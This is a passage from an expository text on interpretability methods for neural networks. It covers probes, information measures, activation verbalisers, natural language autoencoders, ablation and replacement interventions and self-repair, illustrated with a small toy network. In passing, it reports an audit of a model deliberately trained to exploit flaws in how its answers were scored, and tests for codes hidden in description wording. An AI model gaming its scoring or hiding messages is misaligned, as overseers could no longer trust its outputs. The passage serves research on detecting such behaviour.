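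Pimentel and colleagues draw a radical conclusion. A perfect probe would reveal facts about language, such as how much a word's context tells one about its part of speech, and nothing about the network. They also reject the usual preference for simple probes. Any probe's predictions give a lower bound on the mutual information,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q(T | R), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A better probe makes the bound tighter, so anyone who wants to estimate mutual information should use the best probe available, however complex.

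They applied this in eleven languages to multilingual BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, and compared it with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT gave higher estimates for part of speech in only five languages, by at most 9 per cent of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, its largest advantage was 12 per cent, in English. Much of a high part-of-speech score therefore comes from the word's identity.

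### Information for a given class of readers

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but conclude that mutual information was the wrong thing to measure. A layer can contain all of the information even if no practical reader could extract it, like the encrypted file described earlier. The running network shows this difference between containing information and making it extractable.

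The raw inputs carry the full 1 bit about whether the first pair matches, but, as shown earlier, no linear reader can classify all four pairs correctly from them. A linear reader can get at most three right, an accuracy of 75 per cent. For example, the rule "differ if x1 + x2 is above 0.5" is wrong only for 1,1. One layer later, the rule "differ if h1 + h2 is above 0.5" classifies all four correctly. Linear accuracy has risen from 75 to 100 per cent, while the information about this property has stayed at 1 bit.

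V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures this kind of access. V is a family of readers, each of which takes activations and returns a probability for every label. The uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the family is

H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f\[R\](Y)],

where Y is the property and f\[R\](Y) is the probability that reader f gives to the correct label. (The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that the family can reach or approach.) The usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty of a reader that sees no activations:

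I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, computation can increase it.

For linear readers that output probabilities, the raw inputs contain 0 bits of usable information about whether the first pair matches. A linear rule can be 75 per cent accurate and still provide no usable information, because the measure also penalises confident errors. The rule above puts 1,1 on the wrong side of its threshold by 1.5, and each of the other pairs on the right side by only 0.5. However one scales the scores, the penalty for the one error is at least as large as the gain from the three correct answers, and no other linear rule does better than giving both labels a probability of one half. At h1 and h2, a linear reader can give the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the usable information is 1 bit.

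Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of reader family as a hypothesis about the form in which the information is stored, and they deliberately don't recommend one. Linear readers are a reasonable choice for claims about what the next layer could read, since each unit in that layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs.

A second refinement concerns the baseline. The usual method scores one probe on the layer and another on the baseline, and subtracts. This can mislead when the two carry different parts of the property. A layer that carried only the exceptions, the cases where a word doesn't have its commonest tag, would score worse than the input vectors and appear to add nothing. Conditional probing instead gives one probe both sets of activations and the other only the baseline, B:

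I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

For example, let B be the raw pair and R the single unit h1, which is 1 only for the pair 1,0. A linear reader gets 0 bits from B and about 0.31 bits from h1, so the usual subtraction gives 0.31. But x2 − x1 + 2·h1 equals 1 for differing pairs and 0 for matching ones, so a linear reader with access to both B and h1 gets the whole bit. Conditional probing therefore gives a value of 1 bit for h1. This is what h1 adds for an outside reader. The network's later layers couldn't use the combination, because no later unit receives both h1 and the raw inputs.

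Hewitt and colleagues used the method on ELMo, an older language model with an input layer and two context-sensitive layers. Measured by the usual subtraction, usable information about part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first context-sensitive layer to 0.16 in the second. Conditioned on the input layer, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, the apparent decline in later layers came from losing information that was already accessible in the input vectors. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

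V-information ignores how many examples a probe needs. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's description-length probing, also from 2020, takes account of this. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, and a sender who must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can transmit a probe and then correct its mistakes, at a total cost of

L = L(probe) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | rᵢ),

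where L(probe) is the number of bits needed to describe the probe and the sum runs over the examples. An online version avoids having to describe the probe. Both parties train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to predict the next one, and retrain, so the cost is −Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | rᵢ), where pᵢ is the probe trained on the examples before number i. If the activations make the property easy to learn, predictions improve early and the total is low.

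The choice of probe still matters with description length, though less. This measure also distinguishes poorly between sites when there are few inputs. On the raw inputs of the network in our running example, a lookup table with one label for each of the four pairs takes only 4 bits and makes no mistakes. A similar table for English sentences would be impractically large.

### Control tasks

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in the activations or has just learned the task. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might get tag 7 in every sentence. The activations carry information about these tags only through the identity of the word, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of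 probe on the control task. Low selectivity means the probe could have reached its score on the real task by memorising.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to such a task is a trivial lookup table that returns each word's training tag and guesses the most common tag for new words. If 5 per cent of the test words are new and the table guesses wrong on 80 per cent of those, it scores 96 per cent. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

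The disagreement led them to interpret the same ELMo results differently. A probe with a hidden layer found no more information about part of speech in ELMo's second context-sensitive layer than in its input layer, but a linear probe found a difference. Hewitt and Liang took this as a reason to prefer the selective linear probe. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the linear result shows only that the second layer makes the information more accessible. The linear result is therefore the relevant evidence for a claim about access.

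### Networks with random weights

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotional content, using a standard analysis that did not correct for making many comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Sparse autoencoders have found apparently meaningful features in networks with random weights, and even methods that match networks to algorithms can succeed on such networks. Méloux and colleagues also ran 300 film reviews through a BERT with random weights, averaged the activations over each review, and trained a probe that predicted better than chance whether the review was positive.

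Multiple comparisons explain the salmon result but only part of this one. A network with random weights still turns different texts into different vectors, so by Pimentel and colleagues' argument it preserves the information. It can even make the information easier to extract. If we replaced h1 and h2 with a few dozen ReLU units that took x1 and x2 with random weights, a linear reader could almost certainly divide the four pairs in any way, including into matching and differing pairs.

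The table shows the results of applying the measures so far to whether the first pair matches. The control task result is the best linear accuracy, averaged over all sixteen ways of assigning one of two labels to each of the four pairs.

| Site | Mutual information | Usable by linear readers | Best linear accuracy | Accuracy on control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs x1, x2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 75% | 96.9% | −21.9 points |
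| h1, h2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| Wide random layer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Selectivity can distinguish the designed layer from the random one even though accuracy can't, because h1 and h2 have the same values for 0,0 and 1,1, so a probe reading them can't fit labels that differ between those two inputs.

Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical test. The researcher randomises the network's weights B times, runs the whole analysis on each random copy, and computes

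p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

The trained network's result conventionally counts as significant if p is below 0.05. Méloux and colleagues used twenty random copies in each of three experiments, so the smallest possible p was 1/21, or about 0.048, and a layer could pass only by beating all twenty copies.

In the first experiment, with 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. The later layers showed an upward trend, which more copies might have confirmed. In the second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The third tested whether activations for place names predict latitude and longitude. The trained input vectors already contain some geographic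 information, so Méloux and colleagues kept them and randomised only the layers above. The final layers of the trained model did better than the randomised ones.

The third experiment shows that what the test measures depends on which parts of the network are randomised. Randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the input vectors and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers added something. Méloux and colleagues call this check a very low bar. A layer can pass even if the network doesn't use the information. Interventions, such as removing what the probe decoded, can test whether it does.

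### What a failed probe shows

Since a probe gives only a lower bound on mutual information, a low score does not show that information is absent. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, the probe on BERT's vectors, the best of fifty they trained, left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about Turkish parts of speech, while the probe on fastText vectors left only 0.23. They assume that BERT's vectors determine the word. If so, those vectors carry at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's do, and the BERT probe apparently missed at least 0.13 bits.

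A low score is better evidence against accessibility, provided that the claim is about a specified class of readers. Training an ordinary linear probe can't get stuck in a false optimum, so with plentiful data and correct labels, a low score counts against the claim that linear readers could extract the property from that site.

When a linear probe fails, the network may still be able to use the information. On the first hidden layer of the running network, a linear probe for the network's final answer is at most 75 per cent accurate. The rest of the network computes that answer from this layer without error because it has another hidden layer.

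Showing that information is absent requires showing that no reader could recover it. This is easy in the running example, where h1 and h2 have the same values for 0,0 and 1,1, so no reader could use them to tell those inputs apart. In a large network with continuous activations, it is hard to find two inputs that produce exactly the same activations, and a series of failed probes can usually show only that the information is hard to extract.

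### Decoders that answer in words

Some recent methods use a language model as the reader. This model, the verbaliser, receives activations from the target model in place of some of its own, then describes them or answers a question about them in English, so the researcher doesn't have to choose labels in advance. But the verbaliser can also use facts learned in its own training. If someone asks it for the currency of the country that the target is processing, it needs to get only "United States" from the activations and can supply "dollar" itself.

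Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how far this explains published successes, using questions on six kinds of fact, including currencies and the sports that athletes play. One verbaliser, trained to answer questions about activations from a whole layer, averaged 64 per cent on Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The same model also averaged 64 per cent when given only the input text and the question. On a second model, Ministral, the verbaliser averaged 61 per cent and the text-only baseline 68 per cent. An untrained method called Patchscopes did much worse than the text-only baseline on both models.

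They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from a layer's activations, and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. This two-step method matched the trained verbaliser on most tasks, so the verbaliser could have succeeded by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. The benchmark can show whether the target model's activations still contain the input, but not whether the target model has added anything to it.

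To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained target models on invented people. When the invented facts fitted the stereotypes associated with each person's name, the trained verbaliser gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3 per cent. Verbalisers' answers about targets trained on shuffled facts matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, even though the original facts were not in those targets' training data. With wholly invented names and attributes, every score was zero.

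The zeros are failed readings, so they don't show that the activations lacked the facts. In a more informative comparison, Li and colleagues taught the verbaliser about another set of invented people, with at most ten possible answers to each question. The trained verbaliser averaged about 24 per cent when the target had learned the same facts and 27 per cent when it had not. Guessing among so few answers would explain a score above zero, but a decoder that reported the target's knowledge should have done better when the target had learned the facts.

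Newer decoders have more training but face the same problem. The models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) learned from about a million examples to answer questions about activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that such models give vague or invented answers, and that they are hard to evaluate because they might be recovering the input text. The paper's changes to the training improved capability only marginally. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) makes recovering the text an explicit step. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model, with no further training, answers questions from that text. A person can then check the reconstruction, but it may lose anything the target model computed beyond the text.

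Natural language autoencoders do without questions and labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbaliser to describe an activation h and a second model, the reconstructor, to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖².

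For several of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. In the running network, suppose a verbaliser wrote "the second input is larger" whenever h1 and h2 were at (1, 0), and the reconstructor had learned to turn that sentence back into (1, 0). The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was always false.

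Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective does not require the text to relate to the activation's content. They start both models from text summaries to make readable descriptions likely. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. This test would not expose the false description in the example, since a paraphrase of "the second input is larger" could work just as well. They also tested the descriptions more directly by comparing them with the source text. A substantial share of the claims about the text were false, but claims about its general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable. Deleting true claims also harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones,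 but the effect was too noisy to verify any single claim.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found instead that unsupported details increased under the standard training in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. The two results need not conflict, because the models and measures differ. Better reconstruction did not make the individual claims more trustworthy in either case.

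*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks descriptions claim by claim. It compares the original reconstructor with one trained independently, and uses fresh linear probes as readers. It sets the zero point of its reconstruction score at the similarity between a reconstruction and an unrelated activation, so that generic resemblance does not count towards the score.

The verbaliser's own knowledge can confound the test even when the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model whose developers had deliberately trained it to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, partly through documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The verbaliser sometimes named the study, although its additional training data never mentioned it. But it had started as a copy of the audited model, so the name could have come from its own weights. This may not matter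 to an auditor, because the audited model has learned about the study either way, but it weakens the evidence that the activation at a particular word carries the name.

Li and colleagues suggest asking questions that the target and the verbaliser would answer differently from the same text. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, neither the text nor the verbaliser's own memory easily explains the change.

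## Testing whether the network uses the information

Since a probe can't show use, a researcher who wants to test for it has to change the information at the site and measure what happens downstream. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of such a change as

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where x is the input, z the activation at the site, z₁ its normal value and z₂ the value that the researcher puts in its place. The symbol "do" marks an imposed value, and m is the output of interest, for example the score of a particular word. Tests of use differ mainly in where z₂ comes from.

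### Remove, replace or push

To remove information, the researcher chooses a z₂ that no longer depends on it. The crudest choices are zero and the average activation. A finer one is to subtract only the vector's component along a particular direction. In the four-input network, setting both h1 and h2 to (h1 + h2)/2 erases which member of the first pair is larger but preserves h1 + h2. The output stays the same on all sixteen inputs. Setting both units to zero also erases whether the pair matches, and the network then gets only eight inputs right. A drop like this supports the claim that the network used something the removal took away. If nothing changes, the network probably doesn't need the information at that site for that behaviour, provided the removal worked and no other part of the network compensated for it.

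In a replacement test (an interchange intervention), z₂ comes from a run on another input. In the earlier example, exchanging (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the first two hidden units does not change the output, while replacing either with (0, 0) flips the answer. A changed output shows that the later layers depend on some difference between the two runs at that site, so researchers look for pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. An unchanged output is evidence that the network does not use whatever differed.

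Steering adds the same vector to the activations whatever the input. On 0,0,0,0, adding 0.5 to both h1 and h2 raises their sum to 1 and changes the answer to "different". Adding 1 to h1 and subtracting 1 from h2 doesn't change the answer on any input. When steering works, it shows that the rest of the network responds to that direction, but the activations may never vary along it in normal runs. Suppose a fifth hidden unit is 0 on every input but has a connection to the output. It carries no information, yet adding 1 to it could flip the answer. Swapping its value between inputs would change nothing, because the value is always 0. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence of use than a successful replacement, and a failed attempt shows only that adding a vector of that size in that direction made no difference.

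### Information that the task did not require

Two studies from 2020 did much to persuade researchers that probes could not show whether a network uses the information they find. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They then probed the networks' sentence vectors for tense, using new sentences in both tenses. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate when the network had been trained only on the past-tense pairs, and 82.9 per cent when it had been trained on an equally large ordinary sample. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent. The results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject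 and of the object.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, the two scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance and still almost equal. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect whether the c was present with accuracy well above chance, although accuracy was lower for smaller networks.

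These experiments changed the training data, not the activations. They show that a network can carry information that isn't useful for its task. That information may still have had an effect, since a trained network may respond to a variable that doesn't improve its performance.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses six linguistic properties by removing them from its last layer and measuring how well it still predicted words. For each property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP): they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it read from, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until no probe did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly, because in this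 experiment it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
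| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe identified the start of a phrase more accurately than it identified grammatical relations, but removing the information about phrase starts did not reduce performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (p = 0.87). With only six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so comparisons between individual properties are better evidence than the correlation. The sizes of the drops are also hard to compare, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors for grammatical relations but only 22 for the ends of phrases.

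The null result for phrase boundaries holds only for that layer and that behaviour. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end from the last layer lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Accuracy fell further when they removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers. Perhaps BERT uses this information mostly before the last layer.

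### Removing too much or too little

Removing a property can damage information that the researcher wanted to keep. The random control is meant to detect this, and it did when Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment on three of the properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. INLP needed 779 deletions to remove grammatical relations, which lowered BERT's accuracy to 8.7 per cent, but random deletions lowered it further, to 4.7 per cent. Random deletions also did more damage than INLP for fine parts of speech. By the method's own standard, these results were no evidence that BERT used either property, and only coarse parts of speech passed the control.

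More precise methods of removal gave clearer results. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, found by comparing the average activation for that label with the average for all the others. LEACE is proven to remove everything a linear probe could extract. Both methods deleted only 41 directions for grammatical relations. Mean projection lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 per cent and LEACE lowered it to 86.8, while deleting the same number of random directions left it close to 94. The network does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 7 or 15 points, far less than the original 87. Both methods reduced the probe to the same accuracy, so the difference between their effects on word prediction is probably due to what else they changed.

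Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it takes little compute, and adding LEACE if the controls look doubtful. Their other control, which also comes from the original study, gives the network the correct labels back and retrains its final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can explain the earlier drop. In the test on grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 87 per cent after removal with INLP and to about 97 per cent after removal with either of the newer methods.

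A removal can also leave information behind. Suppose a researcher deletes the direction h1 + h2 from the four-input network's first hidden layer. A linear probe can no longer extract any usable information about whether the first pair matches. But the difference h1 − h2 remains, and it is 0 for matching pairs and 1 or −1 for differing ones, so a probe that used only its absolute value could recover the answer. The later layers of this network can't do that because they use only the sum, but the later layers of a language model might. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on subsequent layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. A simple way to detect such recovery is to train a new probe on a layer after the intervention.

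Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of failure. They call an intervention complete if it fully changes or removes its target, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Their judges are validation probes, trained on separate data from the probes that guide the intervention. Completeness is

C = 1 − d(P, P\*),

where P is the set of probabilities that the validation probe gives after the intervention, P\* is what it should give, and d is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If someone tries to turn a singular subject into a plural one and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Removal has a different target, equal probabilities for all labels, and Canby and colleagues rescale the distance so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. If the aim had been to remove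 number altogether, the same 0.9 would be 0.4 away from an even split, and completeness would be 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity, S, compares the probabilities for another property before and after the intervention in a similar way. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

One study tested six methods on how BERT matches verbs to their subjects. In the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, which gives a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same linear probes but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundary instead of projecting it onto the boundary. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83. Changing a value was more reliable than removing it in every layer, though no method was reliable in all layers.

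Part of this difference may come from the measurement. English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural, so no natural activation corresponds to "number removed", and the validation probes were never trained on one. Canby and colleagues suggest this mismatch explains the low scores. The mismatch is also a reason to prefer replacement, because a network's response to an activation that no input produces may reveal little about how it normally uses the information. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method on two other language models. These scores also come from probes, so they cannot rule out information in a form the probes don't detect.

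### Activations outside their normal range

When a unit is set to zero, the rest of the network still receives a number from it, so the unit has not been removed from the computation. In the example network, setting h1 and h2 to zero gives the later layers exactly what they receive when the first pair matches. Setting both to their averages, 0.25 each, gives a sum of 0.5, which no input produces. The network gets eight of the sixteen inputs right after either intervention, but the two interventions cause errors on opposite halves of the inputs.

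| First pair | Second pair | Correct answer | After setting h1, h2 to 0 | After setting h1, h2 to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | same | same | different |
| differ | match | different | same | different |
| match | differ | different | different | same |
| differ | differ | same | different | same |

A researcher who tested only inputs whose first pair matched would find that zeroing the units had no effect, and could wrongly conclude that the network didn't use them. If they replaced the units' values with averages instead, they would find an effect.

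Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such interventions on one scale. They take two inputs that differ in the property of interest. If a is the activation on the original input and a′ the activation on its partner, a dose λ sets the activation to

(a + a′)/2 − (λ/2)(a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the original value, −1 gives the partner's, and 0 gives the value halfway between them. In the running network, if the first pair differs and its partner matches, zeroing the units is a dose of −1 and averaging them is a dose of 0. If the first pair matches, zeroing is a dose of 1, which changes nothing.

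Doses beyond −1 correspond to steering too hard. On the input 1,0,0,0, subtracting 0.5 from both h1 and h2 brings their sum to 0 and changes the answer to "same". Subtracting 1 from both brings the sum to −1, a dose of −3. This raises g2 to 1 and changes the answer back to "different". No input can make the sum negative, so this second change isn't evidence of how the network normally works. Someone who tried only the larger subtraction would see the original answer and might report that the direction had no effect. In the four language models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the measured responses were close to linear between −1 and 1 and levelled off beyond −1. Testing several strengths and comparing them with the range of natural activations would reveal either problem.

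Replacement can still create unnatural states, because activations that are normal separately may never occur together. On any input, g1 is above zero only if g3 is too. Copying g1 alone from a run on 1,0,0,0 into a run on 0,0,0,0 breaks this rule, and the output becomes 1, whereas the intact network outputs only 0 or 0.01.

### Compensation and redundancy

Even a precise removal can have a misleadingly small effect if other components compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the output of one layer's attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text) with the output from unrelated prompts. It compared the direct effect, which is what the component itself adds to the score of the predicted word, with the total effect, which is how much that score changes once the rest of the network has responded. In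 the middle layers of a model with 7 billion parameters, changes in later components restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. A small total effect therefore doesn't show that a component was unimportant in the intact network.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a network compensates when the output of a single attention head is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the compensation is 0.3. They found compensation in several model families, but it was usually partial, and it varied so much from word to word that replacing a head's output sometimes improved the prediction.

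Some of the compensation involved no backup component. Language models rescale their activations by overall size before they produce an output, so removing one contribution can amplify all the others. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation to this rescaling. Zeroing one head in a model's last attention layer sometimes raised the correct word's score, even though the head had been adding to that score.

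Removing a component can have little effect even when the network uses it, because redundant components can compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives someone a drink, three attention heads help the model continue with "Mary". The model scores "Mary" above "John" by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

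Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on separate measurements of each component in the intact network can always distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant component. They instead measure the effect of removing each candidate both before and after removing the main heads, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact network. When they removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, as a control, the method no longer found the backups. The method requires the researcher to know the main components already, so it doesn't help when a study's first removal experiment finds nothing.

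They also checked that the backups were compensating for the removed heads. They removed the main heads again while fixing the suspected backups' outputs at their values from the intact model, and the margin dropped sharply. Researchers who find a surprisingly small effect can use the same test if they have candidate backups to hold fixed.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact network, rather than becoming active only after damage, and that this opposition shrinks when the signal does. The unit g3 in the example network works this way. On the input 1,0,0,0, g1 adds 1 to the output and g3 subtracts 0.99. Setting h1 to zero brings both contributions to zero, so the output falls by 0.01 instead of 1. g3 has only stopped subtracting, although it looks as though it has repaired 99 per cent of the damage.

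Deleting the signal can't distinguish these two explanations, but varying its dose can. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a standing opponent should respond in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in language models that had to say whether factual statements were true. They fitted straight lines to the later components' contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and the lines predicted the contributions at the half-doses with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range. Of the 81 components they could test, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it. They had chosen components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. Still, the results are good evidence that, at least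 on this task, much of what researchers have called repair doesn't require a component that switches on when the signal fails.

### From relevance to role

If intervening on a component changes the output, the component is causally relevant. The change doesn't identify the component's causal role, which is what it contributes to the computation, because removing components with different roles can have the same effect. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and use it to predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change and in which direction, and which should stay the same.

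As shown earlier, setting the unit h2 to zero on 0,1,0,0 flips the answer, so h2 is relevant. It might favour the answer "different", detect that the second input is larger, or be half of a detector for whether the first pair differs. On 0,1,1,0, where both pairs differ, removing h2 raises the output from 0 to 0.01 and changes the answer from "same" to "different", which couldn't happen if h2 simply favoured "different". Swapping (0, 1) for (1, 0) doesn't affect the later layers, though it should if they used h2 to tell which input was larger.

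If h2 is half of a detector for difference, removing it on the input 0,1,1,0 should make the network treat the first pair as matching. According to the table of the network's activations, g3, which indicates whether the first pair differs, should then fall from 1 to 0. g2 should rise from 0 to 1, because the network would treat only the second pair as differing, and g4, which depends on the second pair, should stay at 1. All three activations match these predictions. A test that recorded only whether the answer changed could not have distinguished the roles of g2, g3 and g4.

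The same reasoning applies to language models. If BERT uses parts of speech to decide what kind of word fits, removing that information should do the most harm to predictions of grammatical words such as determiners and conjunctions, because there are few words of each kind. Elazar and colleagues found that when the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 66 points on determiners such as "the" and 74 on conjunctions, but only 9 on nouns. BERT also predicted the wrong kind of word more often, as expected. In a sample of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number for which it predicted a noun or a verb rose from 200 to 3,982.

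A claim about a component's role can also lead to predictions about its weights. Ahmad and colleagues reasoned that a component that responds directly to the main signal should have input weights aligned with the signal's incoming direction. Across the four models, this alignment, measured from the weights alone, had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the strength of the component's response. It predicted the component's effect in the intact model about equally well, but it did not predict whether the response opposed or reinforced the signal. The alignment therefore supports the claim that the component reads the signal, but determining the sign of the response requires the intervention.

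## When reading out and controlling give different answers

A researcher can test the same claim with both a probe and an intervention. Each test can succeed or fail, so there are four possible outcomes, and the four-input network has an example of each.

| Can the probe read it? | Does the intervention change the behaviour? | Example in the four-input network | What one may claim | What remains open |
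|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Whether the first pair matches, at h1 + h2 | The information is accessible, and later layers respond to changes at the site | Whether the probe and the network rely on the same direction |
| Yes | No | Which member of the first pair is larger, at h1 − h2 | The information is accessible, and this intervention does not affect this behaviour | Whether another intervention or another behaviour would reveal use |
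| No | Yes | The final answer, for a linear probe on h1 to h4 | Later layers respond to changes at the site, but these readers can't extract the property | Whether other readers could, and whether such changes occur in normal runs |
| No | No | Whether a matching first pair was 0,0 or 1,1, at h1 and h2 | These two tests found nothing | Whether the information is absent or the tests were too weak |

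In the third row, a linear probe is unreliable, as shown earlier, but replacing all four activations with those from another run always produces the other run's answer. In the fourth row, both tests fail because 0,0 and 1,1 produce the same activations at this site, so there is no difference to read or swap.

We can explain every outcome in this network because we know all its weights. In a large network, a "no" in either column may only mean the test was poor. The kind of intervention also matters, because steering is weaker evidence than replacement whether it succeeds or fails. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 ran both tests and got conflicting results.

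### Readable information that interventions did not move

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that reading out and controlling gave conflicting answers, in both directions, within a single network. They trained a twelve-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in an image, which it did without error on new images. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus one for a "class token" from which it computes its answer. Huang and Chang copied vectors from a run on one image into a run on another with a different count, and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained linear probes to read the count from the same vectors.

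In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the class token with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the token from one image to another changed the answer only in the final layers. On patches that contained an object, probes did poorly in the middle layers, yet copying one of these patches there could change the answer, even when both images had the same object in that place. In the final layers, probes were over 90 per cent accurate on these patches, but copying them had no effect.

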